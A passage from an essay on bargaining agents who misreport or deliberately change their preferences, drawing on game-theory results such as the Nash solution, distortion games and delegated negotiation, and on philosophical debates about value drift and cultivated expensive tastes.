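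The game changes again if hardening doesn't always work. Suppose Ada and Ben can only try to harden fully, and each attempt succeeds with probability *q*. If *q* is below 1/2, Ada should try even if she knows Ben is trying, because the risk that both succeed is small enough. This makes the game a prisoner's dilemma. At *q* = 0.4, both try, 16% of negotiations fail, and each expects 2.28. Unreliable hardening therefore does less damage than reliable hardening, but it is harder for the agents to resist.

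The assumption that nobody can back down fits agents who really change their preferences better than agents who lie about them. Two liars who reach a deadlock can still accept the compromise, although each will want the other to give in first.

### What people do when they can commit

Most people in one experiment made fairly mild use of their power to commit. In *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, Chlaß and Miettinen (2025) had pairs of participants divide 12 euros. One proposed a division, and the other chose the smallest amount they would accept. If they failed to agree, the proposer got 2 euros and the other got nothing.

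In one version, the responder could first make a binding and visible commitment to reject anything below a certain amount. A selfish responder should demand 10 euros, since the proposer would still get 2, the same as with no deal. Responders asked for about half, and they were less aggressive than proposers in the ordinary game without commitments, who had just as strong an incentive to take nearly everything. In another version, both players could commit at the same time, and their commitments clustered even more closely around an equal split. In later rounds, players wasted almost no money in either version, while a significant number of deals still failed in the ordinary game.

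Demanding exactly half is a limited form of hardening that can be stable. Suppose Ada and Ben each reject the other's favourite but still accept the compromise at its full value of 3. Neither gains by hardening further, because if Ben held out for his favourite, Ada would reject it and he would get nothing. So two agents can both be inflexible and lose nothing if they insist on the same deal.

Chlaß and Miettinen think that reciprocity and a concern for equal opportunity best explain the behaviour. If so, the result depends on the participants' motives, which a firm or a program may not share. The participants also made commitments over small sums, and their preferences didn't change. Still, the experiment is a reason to doubt that people who can commit will usually end up in deadlock.

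### Toughness and the risk of breakdown

How often agents deadlock also depends on how much they demand. *Back to Bargaining Basics* (Rasmusen, 2020) describes a standard game in which two players each name a share of a pie, and both get nothing if the shares add up to more than 100%. In one of the game's infinitely many equilibria, each player randomises between demanding 30% and 70%. The larger demand succeeds only if the other player makes the smaller one, so players are indifferent between the two when each demands 30% with probability 3/7. About a third of negotiations then fail, and each player gets 30% of the pie on average. If they randomise between 10% and 90% instead, about 79% of negotiations fail and each player gets 10% on average.

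This works against the kind of liar Armstrong described, who leaves the victim barely more than the disagreement point. The victim loses so little if negotiations fail that it has hardly any reason not to harden too. In the original Chicken example, if giving in were worth 0.1 instead of 1, each agent would harden about 91% of the time, and 83% of negotiations would fail.

Rasmusen's own model lets toughness vary by degrees. Each player chooses a level of toughness, *x*₁ or *x*₂. More toughness brings a larger share of the pie if the players agree, but it also makes it more likely that the talks break down and both get nothing. In his basic case, player 1's share is *x*₁/(*x*₁ + *x*₂) and the probability of breakdown is (*x*₁ + *x*₂)/12. Player 1's expected payoff is the share multiplied by the probability of agreement:

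[1 − (*x*₁ + *x*₂)/12] · *x*₁/(*x*₁ + *x*₂) = *x*₁/(*x*₁ + *x*₂) − *x*₁/12.

This is the formula for the contest over a divisible prize in the previous section, with a unit cost *c* of 1/12 that comes entirely from the risk of losing the deal. Each player therefore chooses a toughness of 1/(4*c*) = 3, and the talks break down with probability 6/12. If they succeed, the players split the pie equally. So half the surplus is again lost on average, and each player expects a quarter of the pie.

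The players still split the pie equally because a player with a larger share has more to lose from a breakdown, and so has less reason to push. Being more skilled at pushing helps surprisingly little. In another of Rasmusen's examples, two equally skilled players fail to reach a deal 60% of the time, and each expects 0.20 of the pie. If one becomes skilled enough at pushing without wrecking the deal to get 80% of any deal reached, the other gets slightly tougher too, and failures rise to about 72%. The stronger player then expects only 0.22, and the weaker one about 0.06.

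The players end up with a lower risk of breakdown if that risk stays low at first and rises steeply later. Rasmusen raises the fraction (*x*₁ + *x*₂)/12 to a power *k* and finds a breakdown probability of 1/(*k* + 1), which is a third for *k* = 2 and a sixth for *k* = 5. Other formulas could make breakdown almost certain. Rasmusen assumes that toughness brings a larger share and more risk, and doesn't try to explain why. Players in his model choose how tough to be, so toughness could stand for a bluff, a stubborn delegate or a real change of preferences.

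As in the earlier contest, more players make things worse, because each then has a small share to lose and is mostly risking what the others would get.

Whether one tough player can put the whole deal at risk may depend on how many players must agree. *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining* analyses players who can declare that they will reject any proposal giving them less than some threshold. Each declaration binds with a given probability. If agreement must be unanimous, an inefficient equilibrium always exists, and efficient ones exist only if the group is small enough and the declarations are reliable enough. If a majority suffices, every equilibrium is efficient, probably because a majority can leave out a player who asks for too much.

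A breakdown may only delay a deal. Rasmusen considers players who try again in the next period whenever talks fail, and who value a later deal less. If they discount each period at 5%, they choose a toughness of about 4.9 and fail to agree in 82% of periods, yet each still expects about 0.41 of the pie. As the discount rate approaches zero, they become even tougher, but the expected loss also approaches zero because each delay barely reduces the value of a deal.

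Ellingsen and Miettinen (2014), in *Tough negotiations*, reach a similar conclusion for commitments that wear off at random. The negotiators start with incompatible offers and wait until one commitment lapses. The terms are more equal when commitments lapse sooner. In a preference race, then, trying again helps only if hardened preferences can soften.

### Caring less about the deal

An agent can harden without singling out particular compromises. It may be enough to care less about what the deal provides. Segendorff (1998), in *Essays on Bargaining and Delegation*, studied two nations that negotiate over a public good such as cutting carbon emissions. Each nation has one unit of resources. It spends a share *x* on the public good, which benefits both nations, and the rest on something that benefits only itself, such as health care. A citizen of nation 1 gets

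*θ*·ln(1 − *x*₁) + *x*₁ + *x*₂,

where *θ* measures the taste for the private good. Left alone, this citizen would spend 1 − *θ* on the public good and ignore the benefit to the other nation.

In Segendorff's numerical example, the decisive citizen in each nation has a *θ* of 0.2. Without negotiations, each nation spends 0.8 on the public good. If these citizens negotiate in person, they agree on 0.9 each, the best equal contribution for both. But each can appoint a negotiator whose taste differs from their own, and the results then depend on who decides what the nation does if talks fail.

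| | Negotiators' *θ* | Spending on the public good | Utility of each decisive citizen |
|---|---|---|---|
| No negotiations | – | 0.80 | 1.28 |
| Decisive citizens negotiate | 0.20 | 0.90 | 1.34 |
| Negotiators, but citizens decide after a breakdown | 0.28 | 0.86 | 1.33 |
| Negotiators also decide after a breakdown | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.22 |

If the citizens keep control after a breakdown, strategic appointments reduce their potential gains from negotiating by about a fifth. They can't end up worse off than without negotiations, because each could always negotiate in person and do at least that well. If the negotiators have control instead, both nations spend less on the public good than if they had never negotiated, and both decisive citizens are worse off.

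Segendorff's formula shows why each nation still appoints such a negotiator. Suppose only nation 1 sends someone with a *θ* of 0.5. If talks failed, he would spend 0.5 on the public good instead of the 0.8 that the citizen who sent him would have spent. Nation 2's citizen would then get about 0.98 instead of 1.28, so she has to offer more to reach an agreement. Under that agreement, nation 1 spends about 0.69 and nation 2 about 0.92. Nation 1's citizen gets 1.38, more than the 1.34 from honest negotiations, while nation 2's gets only 1.10. If nation 2 also sends a similar negotiator, both citizens get 1.22.

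Caring less also changes how the negotiator himself sees the honest compromise. With a *θ* of 0.5, he values an agreement on 0.9 each at about 0.65, but he would get about 0.95 if talks with nation 2's citizen broke down. He therefore prefers disagreement to a deal that the citizen would gladly have accepted. This form of hardening makes him readier to walk away and leaves the other nation worse off if he does.

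Unlike the Chicken example, this is close to a prisoner's dilemma, as Segendorff points out, because a side facing a hardened negotiator does better by sending one too. The two cases differ because the Nash solution here still gives a deal when both sides harden, although a poor one, while in the Chicken example no deal remains. So mutual hardening can do serious damage even if talks never fail.

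The nations could avoid the worst result by keeping control after a breakdown. In Segendorff (1998), *Delegation of Bargaining and Power*, each nation chooses how much of this control to give its negotiator. In equilibrium, each gives all of it, because the stronger threat makes a nation better off whatever the other nation does. Even when the nations fix and reveal the negotiators' powers before choosing whom to send, they pick people who care less about the public good than the nations themselves do.

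When nations differ, they don't always both lose. If the decisive citizen has a *θ* of 0.3 in nation 1 and 0.9 in nation 2, nation 1 does better in equilibrium than if both had negotiated in person, while nation 2 does worse than it would without negotiations. Nation 2 already cares so little about the public good that it can't send a negotiator who cares much less, because *θ* can't exceed 1 in the model. Segendorff concedes that his results depend partly on the particular utility function. They also require that a nation can convince the other that it won't overrule its negotiator after talks break down.

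An agent that modifies its own preferences meets that last condition automatically. After a breakdown it acts on its new preferences, as the more powerful negotiators do, and nobody with the original preferences is left to step in. A liar is more like a citizen who keeps control, except that the liar can still benefit from the threat if the other side believes it.

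## When does universal distortion do no harm?

In some bargaining models, all the agents misreport their preferences as much as they can, and the outcome is still efficient by their original preferences. These distortion games are the strongest evidence against the idea that preference races always destroy value. However, an agent can still end up with less than it would have got if everyone had been honest.

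### Dividing one good

In Crawford and Varian's model, two agents divide a single good by the Nash solution. Each may report any increasing and concave utility function, so an agent can claim to dislike risk or to be neutral about it, but not to enjoy it.

Disliking risk hurts a bargainer because it lowers the risk they will accept for a slightly larger share. In the earlier cake example, Ada values her share at its size and Ben values his at its square root. If they are about to split the cake evenly, each could hold out for another 1% of it at some risk of losing the deal. The extra slice would raise Ada's utility by 2% and Ben's by only 1%, so she would accept a risk of about 2% and he would accept about 1%. The Nash solution moves the split toward the agent who would take the larger risk, until both would take the same one. They would both accept a risk of 1.5% at the familiar split,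 where Ada gets two thirds.

If Ada presents her share raised to the power *a*, and Ben presents his raised to the power *b*, Ada gets *a*/(*a* + *b*). Her share rises with *a* whatever Ben presents, so she should present the highest power allowed. The functions must be concave, so the power can't exceed 1. Both therefore present a power of 1, which means neutrality about risk, and each gets half the cake. This is the earlier contest over a divisible prize, except that the powers are capped and raising them wastes nothing. Crawford and Varian show that, for concave functions in general, each agent does best to present the least risk-averse function available, whatever the other does.

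Kıbrıs (2002) notes in *Misrepresentation of Utilities in Bargaining* that the finding that risk aversion puts a bargainer at a disadvantage extends to the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, to bargaining among more than two agents, and to models where the agents bargain by making offers.

The equal split reduces Ada's share of the cake from two thirds to half. She really is neutral about risk, so she has no room to distort, while Ben can pretend to be like her. The split is still efficient, because any full division of a single good is efficient when both agents always want more of it. The model therefore isn't a very hard test of whether universal distortion is harmless. With several goods, distortion could do more damage by sending goods to the agent who values them less.

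### Several goods and an imaginary market

Sobel's results for several goods compare the distorted outcome with the outcome of an imaginary market. Every agent gets the same amount of play money, and each good has a price. Each agent buys the bundle it likes best among those that it can afford and that contain no more of any good than exists. If the agents together buy exactly the available supply, economists call the result a constrained equal-income competitive equilibrium.

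Suppose Ada and Ben have to divide a stock of coffee, tea and sugar. Ada values all the coffee at 5, all the tea at 3 and all the sugar at 2. Ben values them at 2, 3 and 5, and both value half of a good at half as much. If the prices are 5, 3 and 5, the whole stock costs 13 and each person gets 6.5 to spend. Ada buys the coffee and half the tea, and Ben buys the sugar and the other half of the tea. Each ends up with goods they value at 6.5.

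No other division could make one of them better off without hurting the other. Any bundle Ada prefers to her own must cost more than 6.5, or she would have bought it. Any bundle Ben likes at least as much as his own must cost at least 6.5. Together the two bundles would cost more than 13, which is the price of the whole stock, so the stock can't supply both. The same argument applies to any number of agents and goods, as long as agents always want more.

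Sobel showed in 1981 that any such market allocation, judged by the agents' true preferences, is an equilibrium outcome of the distortion game under a class of rules that includes the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions. In the example, both partners present the market prices, 5, 3 and 5. Under either rule, an agent gets at least half of the utility it claims to get from the whole stock. So whatever Ada presents, Ben gets goods worth at least 6.5 at those prices, which leaves her at most 6.5. That is her market budget, and she already has the best bundle it can buy.

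If Ben reported his true values of 2, 3 and 5, the rule would guarantee him only 5 out of 10. The sugar alone would meet that guarantee, so Ada could get both the coffee and the tea, worth 8 to her. By exaggerating how much he wants the coffee, Ben makes her give something up to get it. Both partners lie about their values, but the coffee still goes to Ada and the sugar to Ben.

Sobel later extended the result to relative utilitarianism and any number of agents, in a working paper of 1998 that a journal published in 2001. This rule doesn't guarantee anyone half, so the agents need different lies. Take the single cake again. If Ben presents his share at face value and Ada claims that 90% of the cake would satisfy her completely, the sum of utilities is largest when she gets 90%. She gains by seeming more averse to risk, where under the Nash solution she would gain by seeming less so. Ben can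 protect himself by claiming that half the cake would satisfy him completely. Each slice of his half then counts double, and Ada can't outbid him for any of it, because her whole scale only runs to 1. If both make this claim, they get half each. (This requires the rule to accept functions that level off.)

So the race in concentration can stabilise if the agents can divide the goods. Sobel also gives conditions under which the market allocations are the only outcomes of equilibria in which no agent randomises.

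Without such conditions, these theorems show only that a good equilibrium exists, not that the agents will find it. Kıbrıs points out that the outcome after manipulation may not even be efficient. Two agents who present linear functions in equilibrium always reach a market allocation, so a planner could get one by accepting only linear functions. Kıbrıs proves the same for more than two agents if everyone also prefers having some of every good to having none of one.

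Velez and Thomson (2012), in *Let them cheat!*, proved a stronger result for a different rule. The rule measures an agent's sacrifice by the size of the set of possible bundles it would prefer to its own, and makes these sacrifices equal and as small as possible. If all goods are normal, meaning people buy more of each as they get richer, the equilibrium outcomes of the distortion game are exactly the equal-income market allocations, so every equilibrium is efficient. If some goods are not normal, other outcomes can occur. The rule depends only on which bundles an agent prefers, not how strongly, so Ada and Ben would gain nothing under it by inflating their functions or seeming bolder. They could still lie about how much coffee they would trade for sugar.

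*The Walrasian rule is OM* finds that the market rule is open to obvious manipulation, so these results don't mean that a market would make agents honest.

### Public goods

Market allocations are a less reliable guide when the agents bargain over something they all share. Kıbrıs studied agents who decide how much of a public good to produce and who pays for it. The benchmark is a Lindahl allocation, in which each agent pays a personal price per unit, the prices add up to the cost of a unit, and all the agents want the same amount at those prices. Every such allocation is again an equilibrium outcome of the distortion game, but the game can also have bad equilibria, even if the agents present only linear functions.

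Suppose a unit of the public good costs 1 and is worth 0.6 to each of two agents. They should produce it, because it is worth 1.2 in total. But if both claim it is worth only 0.1 to them, a rule that leaves nobody below the disagreement point can charge each of them at most 0.1 per unit, so they produce nothing. Neither gains by admitting its true value, because the other would still pay at most 0.1, leaving it to pay at least 0.9 for a unit worth 0.6 to it.

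Kıbrıs rules out such equilibria by assuming that the agents prefer having a little of both the public and the private good to any bundle that lacks one of them. An agent who would otherwise get none of the public good will then pay whatever share the other leaves unpaid. Without this assumption, the choice of rule can also lead to an inefficient outcome. In one of Kıbrıs's examples, the rule favours one agent or the other, depending on whether the first agent's claimed value for the public good passes a threshold. The agents produce 0.7 units, although both would be better off with 0.8 units paid for by the first agent.

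### When agents may claim anything

Crawford and Varian's cap comes from the ban on claiming to enjoy risk. Gómez (2003), in *Bargaining and Incentive Compatibility*, removed that ban. Gómez argues that an arbitrator could impose it, but that there is no reason to expect a liar to respect it when two parties bargain without an arbitrator. In his version, the agents' rankings of the goods are public, and the agents can distort only the strength of their preferences.

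His example has two goods that both agents want in equal proportions, so it works like dividing the cake when Ada's utility equals her share and Ben's equals the square root of his. If both are honest, Ben gets 1/3 and Ada 2/3. If they may report only concave utility functions, they get half each. If they may report any increasing function, Ben can end up with any share from 1/4 to 1/2.

The limits depend on what happens when the claims are incompatible. Ada might claim that three quarters of the cake is worth only half as much to her as the whole. The Nash solution guarantees her half of her claimed utility, so she must get at least three quarters. If Ben claims that he needs half the cake to reach half of his own utility, no division can meet both guarantees. In Gómez's game, a coin toss then decides who gets the whole cake. (Nash's rule would do the same here if lotteries were allowed.)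 The coin toss is worth 0.5 to each partner. Because Ben has square-root utility, a quarter of the cake is as good for him as the coin toss, while Ada needs half. Any division that gives both at least that much can be an equilibrium outcome.

An agent who can commit to a claim first can therefore choose the division. If Ada moves first, she can take almost three quarters, and Ben will accept because the coin toss would be slightly worse for him. If Ben moves first, he can take almost half. Moving first doesn't help when only concave functions are allowed, because each agent's best claim is then the same whatever the other does. Gómez also notes that this restriction favours the more risk-averse agent. Ben's half is the most he could get in any efficient equilibrium of the unrestricted game.

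If both make their highest claims, they get the coin toss, and this is an equilibrium too. Neither can gain by backing down alone, because the other's claim leaves nothing better than the coin toss. It is also wasteful, because Ben would be just as happy with a quarter of the cake for certain and Ada with half, which would leave a quarter over.

The coin toss makes this failure fairly mild. If clashing claims instead left both agents with nothing, any division could be an equilibrium, and whoever committed first could take almost the whole cake. Two agents who both made extreme claims would get nothing, as in the game of Chicken between two hardened agents.

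### When a narrow range of claims causes the waste

Limits on what agents may present can also do harm. *On the Actual Inefficiency of Efficient Negotiation Methods* (Barzanti and Mastroleo, 2018) studies methods that pick a single deal when the status quo is one of the possible deals. It shows that if such a method for two parties always picks a deal that is efficient according to the reported preferences, at least one party can gain by lying. If the method also treats the parties alike, both can gain by lying.

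But lying doesn't always make the result inefficient. Under the Nash solution, a party can lie by raising its reported gains over the status quo to ever higher powers. This exaggerates how much it prefers its favourite deals but doesn't change how it ranks them. As the power grows, the outcome approaches the best deal for the liar that the other party would still accept. Armstrong's liar can reach the same result by devaluing compromises, but raising gains to a power also leaves the set of efficient deals unchanged. Under an egalitarian rule, which tries to make the parties' gains equal, the liar shrinks its whole utility function instead of inflating it. It then seems to have gained little, so the rule gives it more.

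Barzanti and Mastroleo conclude that manipulation doesn't make the method inefficient if each party's best lie leaves the set of efficient deals unchanged. This holds for both of these rules. Two parties who keep raising their powers under the Nash solution always get an efficient split in the proportion *a*/(*a* + *b*), but each still has a reason to exaggerate further. Gómez's agents lose value through coin tosses and broken-off talks, neither of which happens under this method.

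Under some methods, a lie can succeed only if it changes which deals appear efficient. Barzanti and Mastroleo construct one whose outcome depends only on the set of efficient deals. Other methods become inefficient only because the parties have to choose their functions from a narrow class. One of the paper's examples is negotiation software that lets each party enter only a few weights.

Suppose Ada and Ben split a budget among her project, a shared project and his project. Each enters three percentages, which the software multiplies by the logarithms of the amounts spent. Ada's true weights are 70, 30 and 0, and Ben's are 0, 30 and 70. Under the plain sum, the software averages the two entries.

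| | Ada's project | Shared project | Ben's project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both honest | 35% | 30% | 35% |
| Only Ada lies | 45.5% | 19.5% | 35% |
| Both lie | 41% | 18% | 41% |

Ada does best against an honest Ben by entering 91 for her own project, 9 for the shared one and 0 for his, since he will support the shared project anyway. She gains as much as she would if the budget grew by almost 6%, while he loses as much as he would from a 12% cut. If each responds optimally to the other, both enter about 82 for their own project and 18 for the shared one, and each loses as much as they would from a budget cut of about 4%. This result is inefficient because both really want 30% of the budget to go to the shared project.

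The partners can't exaggerate how strongly they feel without also misstating what they want. If the software let Ada double all her weights, she would get more for her own project and the shared one would keep its 30%. Barzanti and Mastroleo say more generally that a wider class of functions can remove this kind of inefficiency. Crawford and Varian's cap is harmless because agents dividing a single good can exaggerate up to it without misstating what they want.

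### When the preferences really change

The harmless results depend on goods that agents can divide, suitable limits on the preferences they may present, a deal that doesn't break down, and distortion that takes no effort or resources. Whether goods are divisible doesn't depend on whether agents lie about their preferences or change them. When goods can't be divided, money can sometimes compensate. Velez (2012), in *Sincere and sophisticated players in the envy-free allocation problem*, studied agents who share indivisible goods and money under rules that leave nobody preferring another's share. In that setting, an agent that expects its worst equilibrium outcome loses nothing by committing to be honest.

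The other conditions are harder to meet when agents really change their preferences. If the change has drawbacks, the prisoner's dilemma returns, even with a single good. Suppose Ada and Ben both start with square-root utility and can make themselves risk-neutral. If neither does, they split the cake evenly and each gets a utility of about 0.71. If only Ada does, she gets two thirds of the cake, worth about 0.82 to her original self. If both do, they split it evenly again. A drawback worth less than about 0.11 won't deter either of them, so both change and end up worse off than if neither had.

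An arbitrator can reject a report that an agent enjoys risk, but may have no power over what the agent really enjoys. Gómez's agents who made incompatible claims could still see that the coin toss was a bad deal, and might agree to a fixed split instead. If they had really come to love risk, they would prefer the coin toss and turn down the split. Visibly changing one's preferences is also a way to commit first, so agents might rush to change theirs before the others do.

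Some changes in preferences would at least stop. *Self-optimality and efficiency in utility distortion games* (1992) calls a set of preferences self-optimal if agents who really had them could all report them honestly in equilibrium, and uses this idea to characterise the efficient equilibria of a bargaining game. The idea also suggests that agents able to change their own preferences would stop once those preferences were self-optimal, because none would then gain, by its new preferences, from changing again while the others stayed the same. The values of 5, 3 and 5 that Ada and Ben presented for coffee, tea and sugar are self-optimal under the Nash solution.

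But if the partners really adopted those values, they might no longer divide the goods efficiently. When both present the same utility function, many divisions tie. In Sobel's 1981 game, partners who are lying use the tie-breaking rules to send the coffee to Ada and the sugar to Ben. Partners who had really changed would be just as happy if Ada got the sugar and Ben got the coffee, with half the tea each. That division would give each of them goods worth 3.5 by their original preferences, instead of 6.5.

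They could avoid this by fixing the tie-breaking rule before they change, or by stopping slightly short of the full change. If Ada adopted values of 5.1, 3 and 4.9, and Ben 4.9, 3 and 5.1, the Nash solution would still give her the coffee and him the sugar. By her original preferences, she could gain at most 0.1 from changing further.

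## What is lost when agents keep the preferences they adopted?

An agent that has modified itself carries its new preferences into decisions unrelated to the bargain. Writers on AI use the term "value drift" for the movement of an agent's preferences away from those it started with. In a preference race, drift is a disadvantage of self-modification that misreporting doesn't have.

Suppose Ada and Ben can take on a garden together. It would yield one crate of fruit for them to divide and a crate of flowers for each. If they can't agree, there is no garden. Each has the utility function √*x* + √*y*, where *x* is the fruit they get and *y* the flowers. The Nash bargaining solution splits the fruit equally, giving each a utility of √½ + 1, or about 1.71.

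Each partner would lose the flowers if the talks failed, so each has a reason not to push too hard for the fruit. If Ada stops caring about flowers, her utility function becomes √*x* and she has less to lose. The Nash solution then gives her three quarters of the fruit. She also gets her flowers, so her utility by her original preferences is 1.87, a gain of 0.16.

Later, Ada has a budget of 1 to spend at a market where a crate of either good costs 1. With her original preferences she would have bought half a crate of each, worth √2, or about 1.41. Now she buys a whole crate of fruit, worth 1 by her original preferences. She loses 0.41, or 29%, which is more than twice what she gained in the bargain. If she had merely pretended not to care about flowers, she would have kept the gain and lost nothing at the market. If Ben drops flowers too, they split the fruit equally again, so neither gains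 from the bargain and both still lose at the market.

### Small changes and repeated rounds

Ada can care less about flowers without stopping completely. The next table shows what happens if she lowers the weight on √*y* while Ben's preferences stay the same, with gains and losses measured by her original preferences.

| Ada's weight on flowers | Her share of the fruit | Gain in the bargain | Loss at the market |
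|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 3/4 | 55% | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| 1/2 | 61% | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| 1/4 | 68% | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| 0 | 75% | 0.16 | 0.41 |

If Ada expects to go to the market, she won't drop flowers altogether, but she still does better to care a little less about them. Near the best mix of fruit and flowers, buying slightly more of one and less of the other makes almost no difference to her, but even a slight change in her preferences changes the bargain. Later decisions therefore limit how much she changes her preferences, but they don't stop her from changing them.

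Small changes in preferences can add up. Suppose the partners make a similar deal every year, with a budget of 1 after each deal, and each year they can either halve their weight on flowers or leave it alone. If they consider only the coming budget, halving is better whatever the other does, so both halve it every year. Judged by their original preferences, they lose 5% at the market in the first year, 14% in the second and 21% in the third.

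The loss doesn't look that bad to the agents at the time. Judged by the preferences they hold just before each change, they lose 5% from the first year's cut, about 2% from the second and less than 1% from the third. The losses shrink because the agents care less about flowers after each change, so they mind less about giving up more of them. An agent that planned several years ahead by its original preferences would foresee the whole loss. Whether an agent built to protect its goals would accept even the first cut is a separate question.

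Ada also has no reason to return to her old preferences once she has dropped flowers. If she did, she would spend half her budget on flowers and have only half a crate of fruit, which is worth 0.71 instead of 1 by her new preferences, again a loss of 29%.

### Original or adopted preferences

So the two sets of preferences disagree about what Ada should have done. These are the values of her trip to the market:

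| | If she keeps her preferences | If she drops flowers |
|---|---|---|
| By her original preferences | 1.41 | 1 |
| By her adopted preferences | 0.71 | 1 |

The best argument for using the adopted preferences is that Ada has to live with them. After the change, nobody wants flowers, and it seems odd to call her worse off for lacking something she doesn't want. Bykvist (2007), in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, makes a similar argument about people whose choices will shape what they want, such as a philosopher who could become a folk fiddler and would come to prefer whichever life he chose. In Bykvist's view, a life is as good for you as you find it while leading it, regardless of how you would have felt about it in another life. McKerlie (2007), in *Comments on Krister Bykvist ‘Prudence for Changing Selves’*, agrees with the general approach.

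This view compares how Ada would value her purchases if she had kept her original preferences (1.41) with how she values them now that she has changed (1), rather than letting the adopted preferences alone decide. By this comparison, she should have kept her original preferences. Bykvist also assumes that a person's attitudes are rational, autonomous and constant throughout each life. But Ada's preferences change partway through, and it is debatable whether a preference she adopted to win a bargain is autonomous in the right way.

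Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, gives weight to both present and future values. In one example, Aneri can become a police officer or a conservation officer. By her present values, police work is worth 3 to her and conservation work 5. If she joins the police, she will come to value conformity more, and police work will then be worth 10. If her present self has weight *α* and her future self has weight 1 − *α*, police work is worth 3*α* + 10(1 − *α*), which is more than the 5 for conservation work if *α* is below 5/7.

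Pettigrew thinks it would be parochial to look only to your present values, because you could never escape them. But he also asks what it would mean to value something if you would happily do anything that changed your values, as long as you got more of what you then wanted. *Well-Being, The Self, and Radical Change* (2019) raises a related difficulty for theories based only on how well off the future person will be. On these theories, it is hard to explain why many radical changes seem bad for the person who undergoes them.

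Counting only adopted preferences would also reward manipulation. Someone could give Ada less and still count as making her better off, provided they got her to want less. Her approval afterwards wouldn't show that the change was good for her. Pettigrew reports a similar worry that L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein raised about nudges, which steer people's choices without forcing them. People may approve of a nudge later only because it changed their values.

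Unlike most of these philosophical examples, a preference race gives us a reason to favour the original preferences. Aneri's values would change as a by-product of her career, and another of Pettigrew's characters, who cares only for serious things, wants to become a little more frivolous. Ada made herself care less about flowers only to get more of what she originally wanted, so it is fair to ask whether it worked. That doesn't settle how others should treat her once she has changed.

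### When everyone's utility doubles

Comparing Ada's old and new preferences also requires a common scale. Her new function could equally be 2√*x*, since it would lead to the same choices. Her crate of fruit would then be worth 2, and Bykvist's comparison would favour the change. Pettigrew's weighted average would favour it too, if her original self had a weight below about 0.59.

The same problem arises when every agent inflates its preferences. In the first example of the two partners founding a firm, Ada won matters worth 5 to her and Ben won matters worth 9 to him, for a total of 14. If both double their utility functions, measured welfare rises to 28, although each still wins the same matters.

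Their frustrated demands double as well, from 5 to 10 for Ada and from 1 to 2 for Ben. If frustration counts against welfare, the net total rises from 8 to 16. In the advertising example, where both partners had only losses, the combined loss rises from 1/2 to 1. So the same change makes one pair look better off and the other worse off, although neither pair's decision has changed.

Doubling could still be a real change. Pettigrew treats the strength of a desire as a real quantity that shows in a person's disappointment and hope as well as in their choices. On that view, Ada might make the same choices as before and feel twice as strongly about them, though we couldn't tell from the numbers alone whether she does.

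Rescaling everyone's utility to run from 0 to 1 would cancel the doubling, but Pettigrew objects that it makes welfare depend on what people happen to imagine. His character Michael keeps thinking up worse nightmares. Each becomes the new zero, so the measured value of a lemon ice cream rises even though he likes it no more. Pettigrew would instead ask people to compare differences, for example whether the value they give one outcome has risen by as much as two other outcomes used to differ in value. That may work for someone making a private decision, but in a race, an agent that gains by seeming intense has a reason to exaggerate.

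Philosophers also disagree about how much frustration should count. Bykvist says that "the absence of a good does not make a bad", so missing out on something lowers welfare only if the person dislikes the life they have. Dworkin (1981), in *What Is Equality?*, imagines Jack, who has grand ambitions and will always regret not having more. Dworkin argues that we can't tell how much of this regret is reasonable without first deciding what Jack's fair share would be, and that we can't use his regret to decide that share.

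This suggests a measure that depends on neither set of preferences, such as money or enjoyment. Nobody gets richer by feeling more strongly about money. But by that measure Ada loses nothing at the market, because her budget is the same either way. Dworkin points out a different problem with enjoyment. People differ in how much they care about it, so making them equally happy can leave them unequal in things they value more. Voorhoeve, in *Preference Change and Interpersonal Comparisons of Welfare*, requires a public standard of welfare to reflect, as far as is reasonable, what each person wants and how much it matters to them. The more closely a measure meets that requirement, the harder it is to keep it independent of preferences that people can change.

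### Tastes cultivated on purpose

Philosophers have discussed what society owes to people who make themselves harder to please. Dworkin's best-known example is Louis. Cohen (1989), in *On the Currency of Egalitarian Justice*, describes him as needing ancient claret and plovers' eggs to reach an ordinary level of welfare. Louis trained himself to have these tastes, and a society that aimed to equalize welfare would have to give him extra money.

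Suppose Louis and a neighbour share a budget of 1 under such a rule. At first, each gets one unit of welfare per unit of money, so they split the budget equally. Then Louis cultivates his taste and gets only half as much welfare from each unit of money. To keep their welfare equal, the rule now gives him 2/3 of the budget and his neighbour 1/3.

| | Each one's money | Welfare by original tastes | Welfare by present tastes |
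|---|---|---|---|
| Neither changes | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| Only Louis changes | 2/3, 1/3 | 2/3, 1/3 | 1/3, 1/3 |
| Both change | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/4, 1/4 |

Louis gains from the change when judged by his original tastes but loses when judged by his present ones. That loss may be why Kaplow (2006), in *Choosing Expensive Tastes*, calls such a choice seemingly irrational and asks whether people would really make it. If both neighbours change, the race does no harm when measured by their original tastes but halves their welfare when measured by their present ones. Using the adopted preferences therefore makes the outcome look worse here, whereas it makes the outcome look better when everyone doubles their utility.

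Dworkin would refuse Louis the extra money because he thinks justice requires equal resources, however much welfare people get from them. Cohen would also refuse, but because Louis chose his taste. He thinks people may cultivate any tastes they like, but it is "nobody else's business to pick up the tab". Unlike Dworkin, he would help someone who loves photography, can't afford it, and could not have avoided disliking fishing, a cheaper hobby.

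Both answers separate how well off Ada is with her new preferences from whether those preferences entitle her to a larger share, which are easy to confuse in a preference race. Cohen can accept that Louis is miserable without claret and still deny that others should pay for it. A group could likewise count adopted preferences when judging how well off its members are, but give those preferences no extra influence over its decisions.

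Cohen's test is harder to apply when somebody else made the choice. If parents instil an expensive taste in a child, the child didn't choose it, so Cohen's view supports compensating the child, and the parents' tactic works. The same would be true of a delegate whose principal had designed its preferences. Cohen also doesn't think that every cultivated taste loses its claim to compensation. In his example, Jude had very modest desires until he read Hemingway and took up watching bullfights. Jude still needs less money than other people to be as well off as they are, and Cohen sees no clear injustice in paying for his trips to Spain.

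### Losses on every measure

In some cases, an alternative would have been better by every measure, so the loss doesn't depend on which measure is right. Wasted effort is the clearest case. In the contest over a divisible prize, each partner put in effort worth a quarter of the prize and got the same equal division they could have had without any effort. Saving that effort would have been better in money, by their original preferences, and by any adopted preferences that still value what they gave up.

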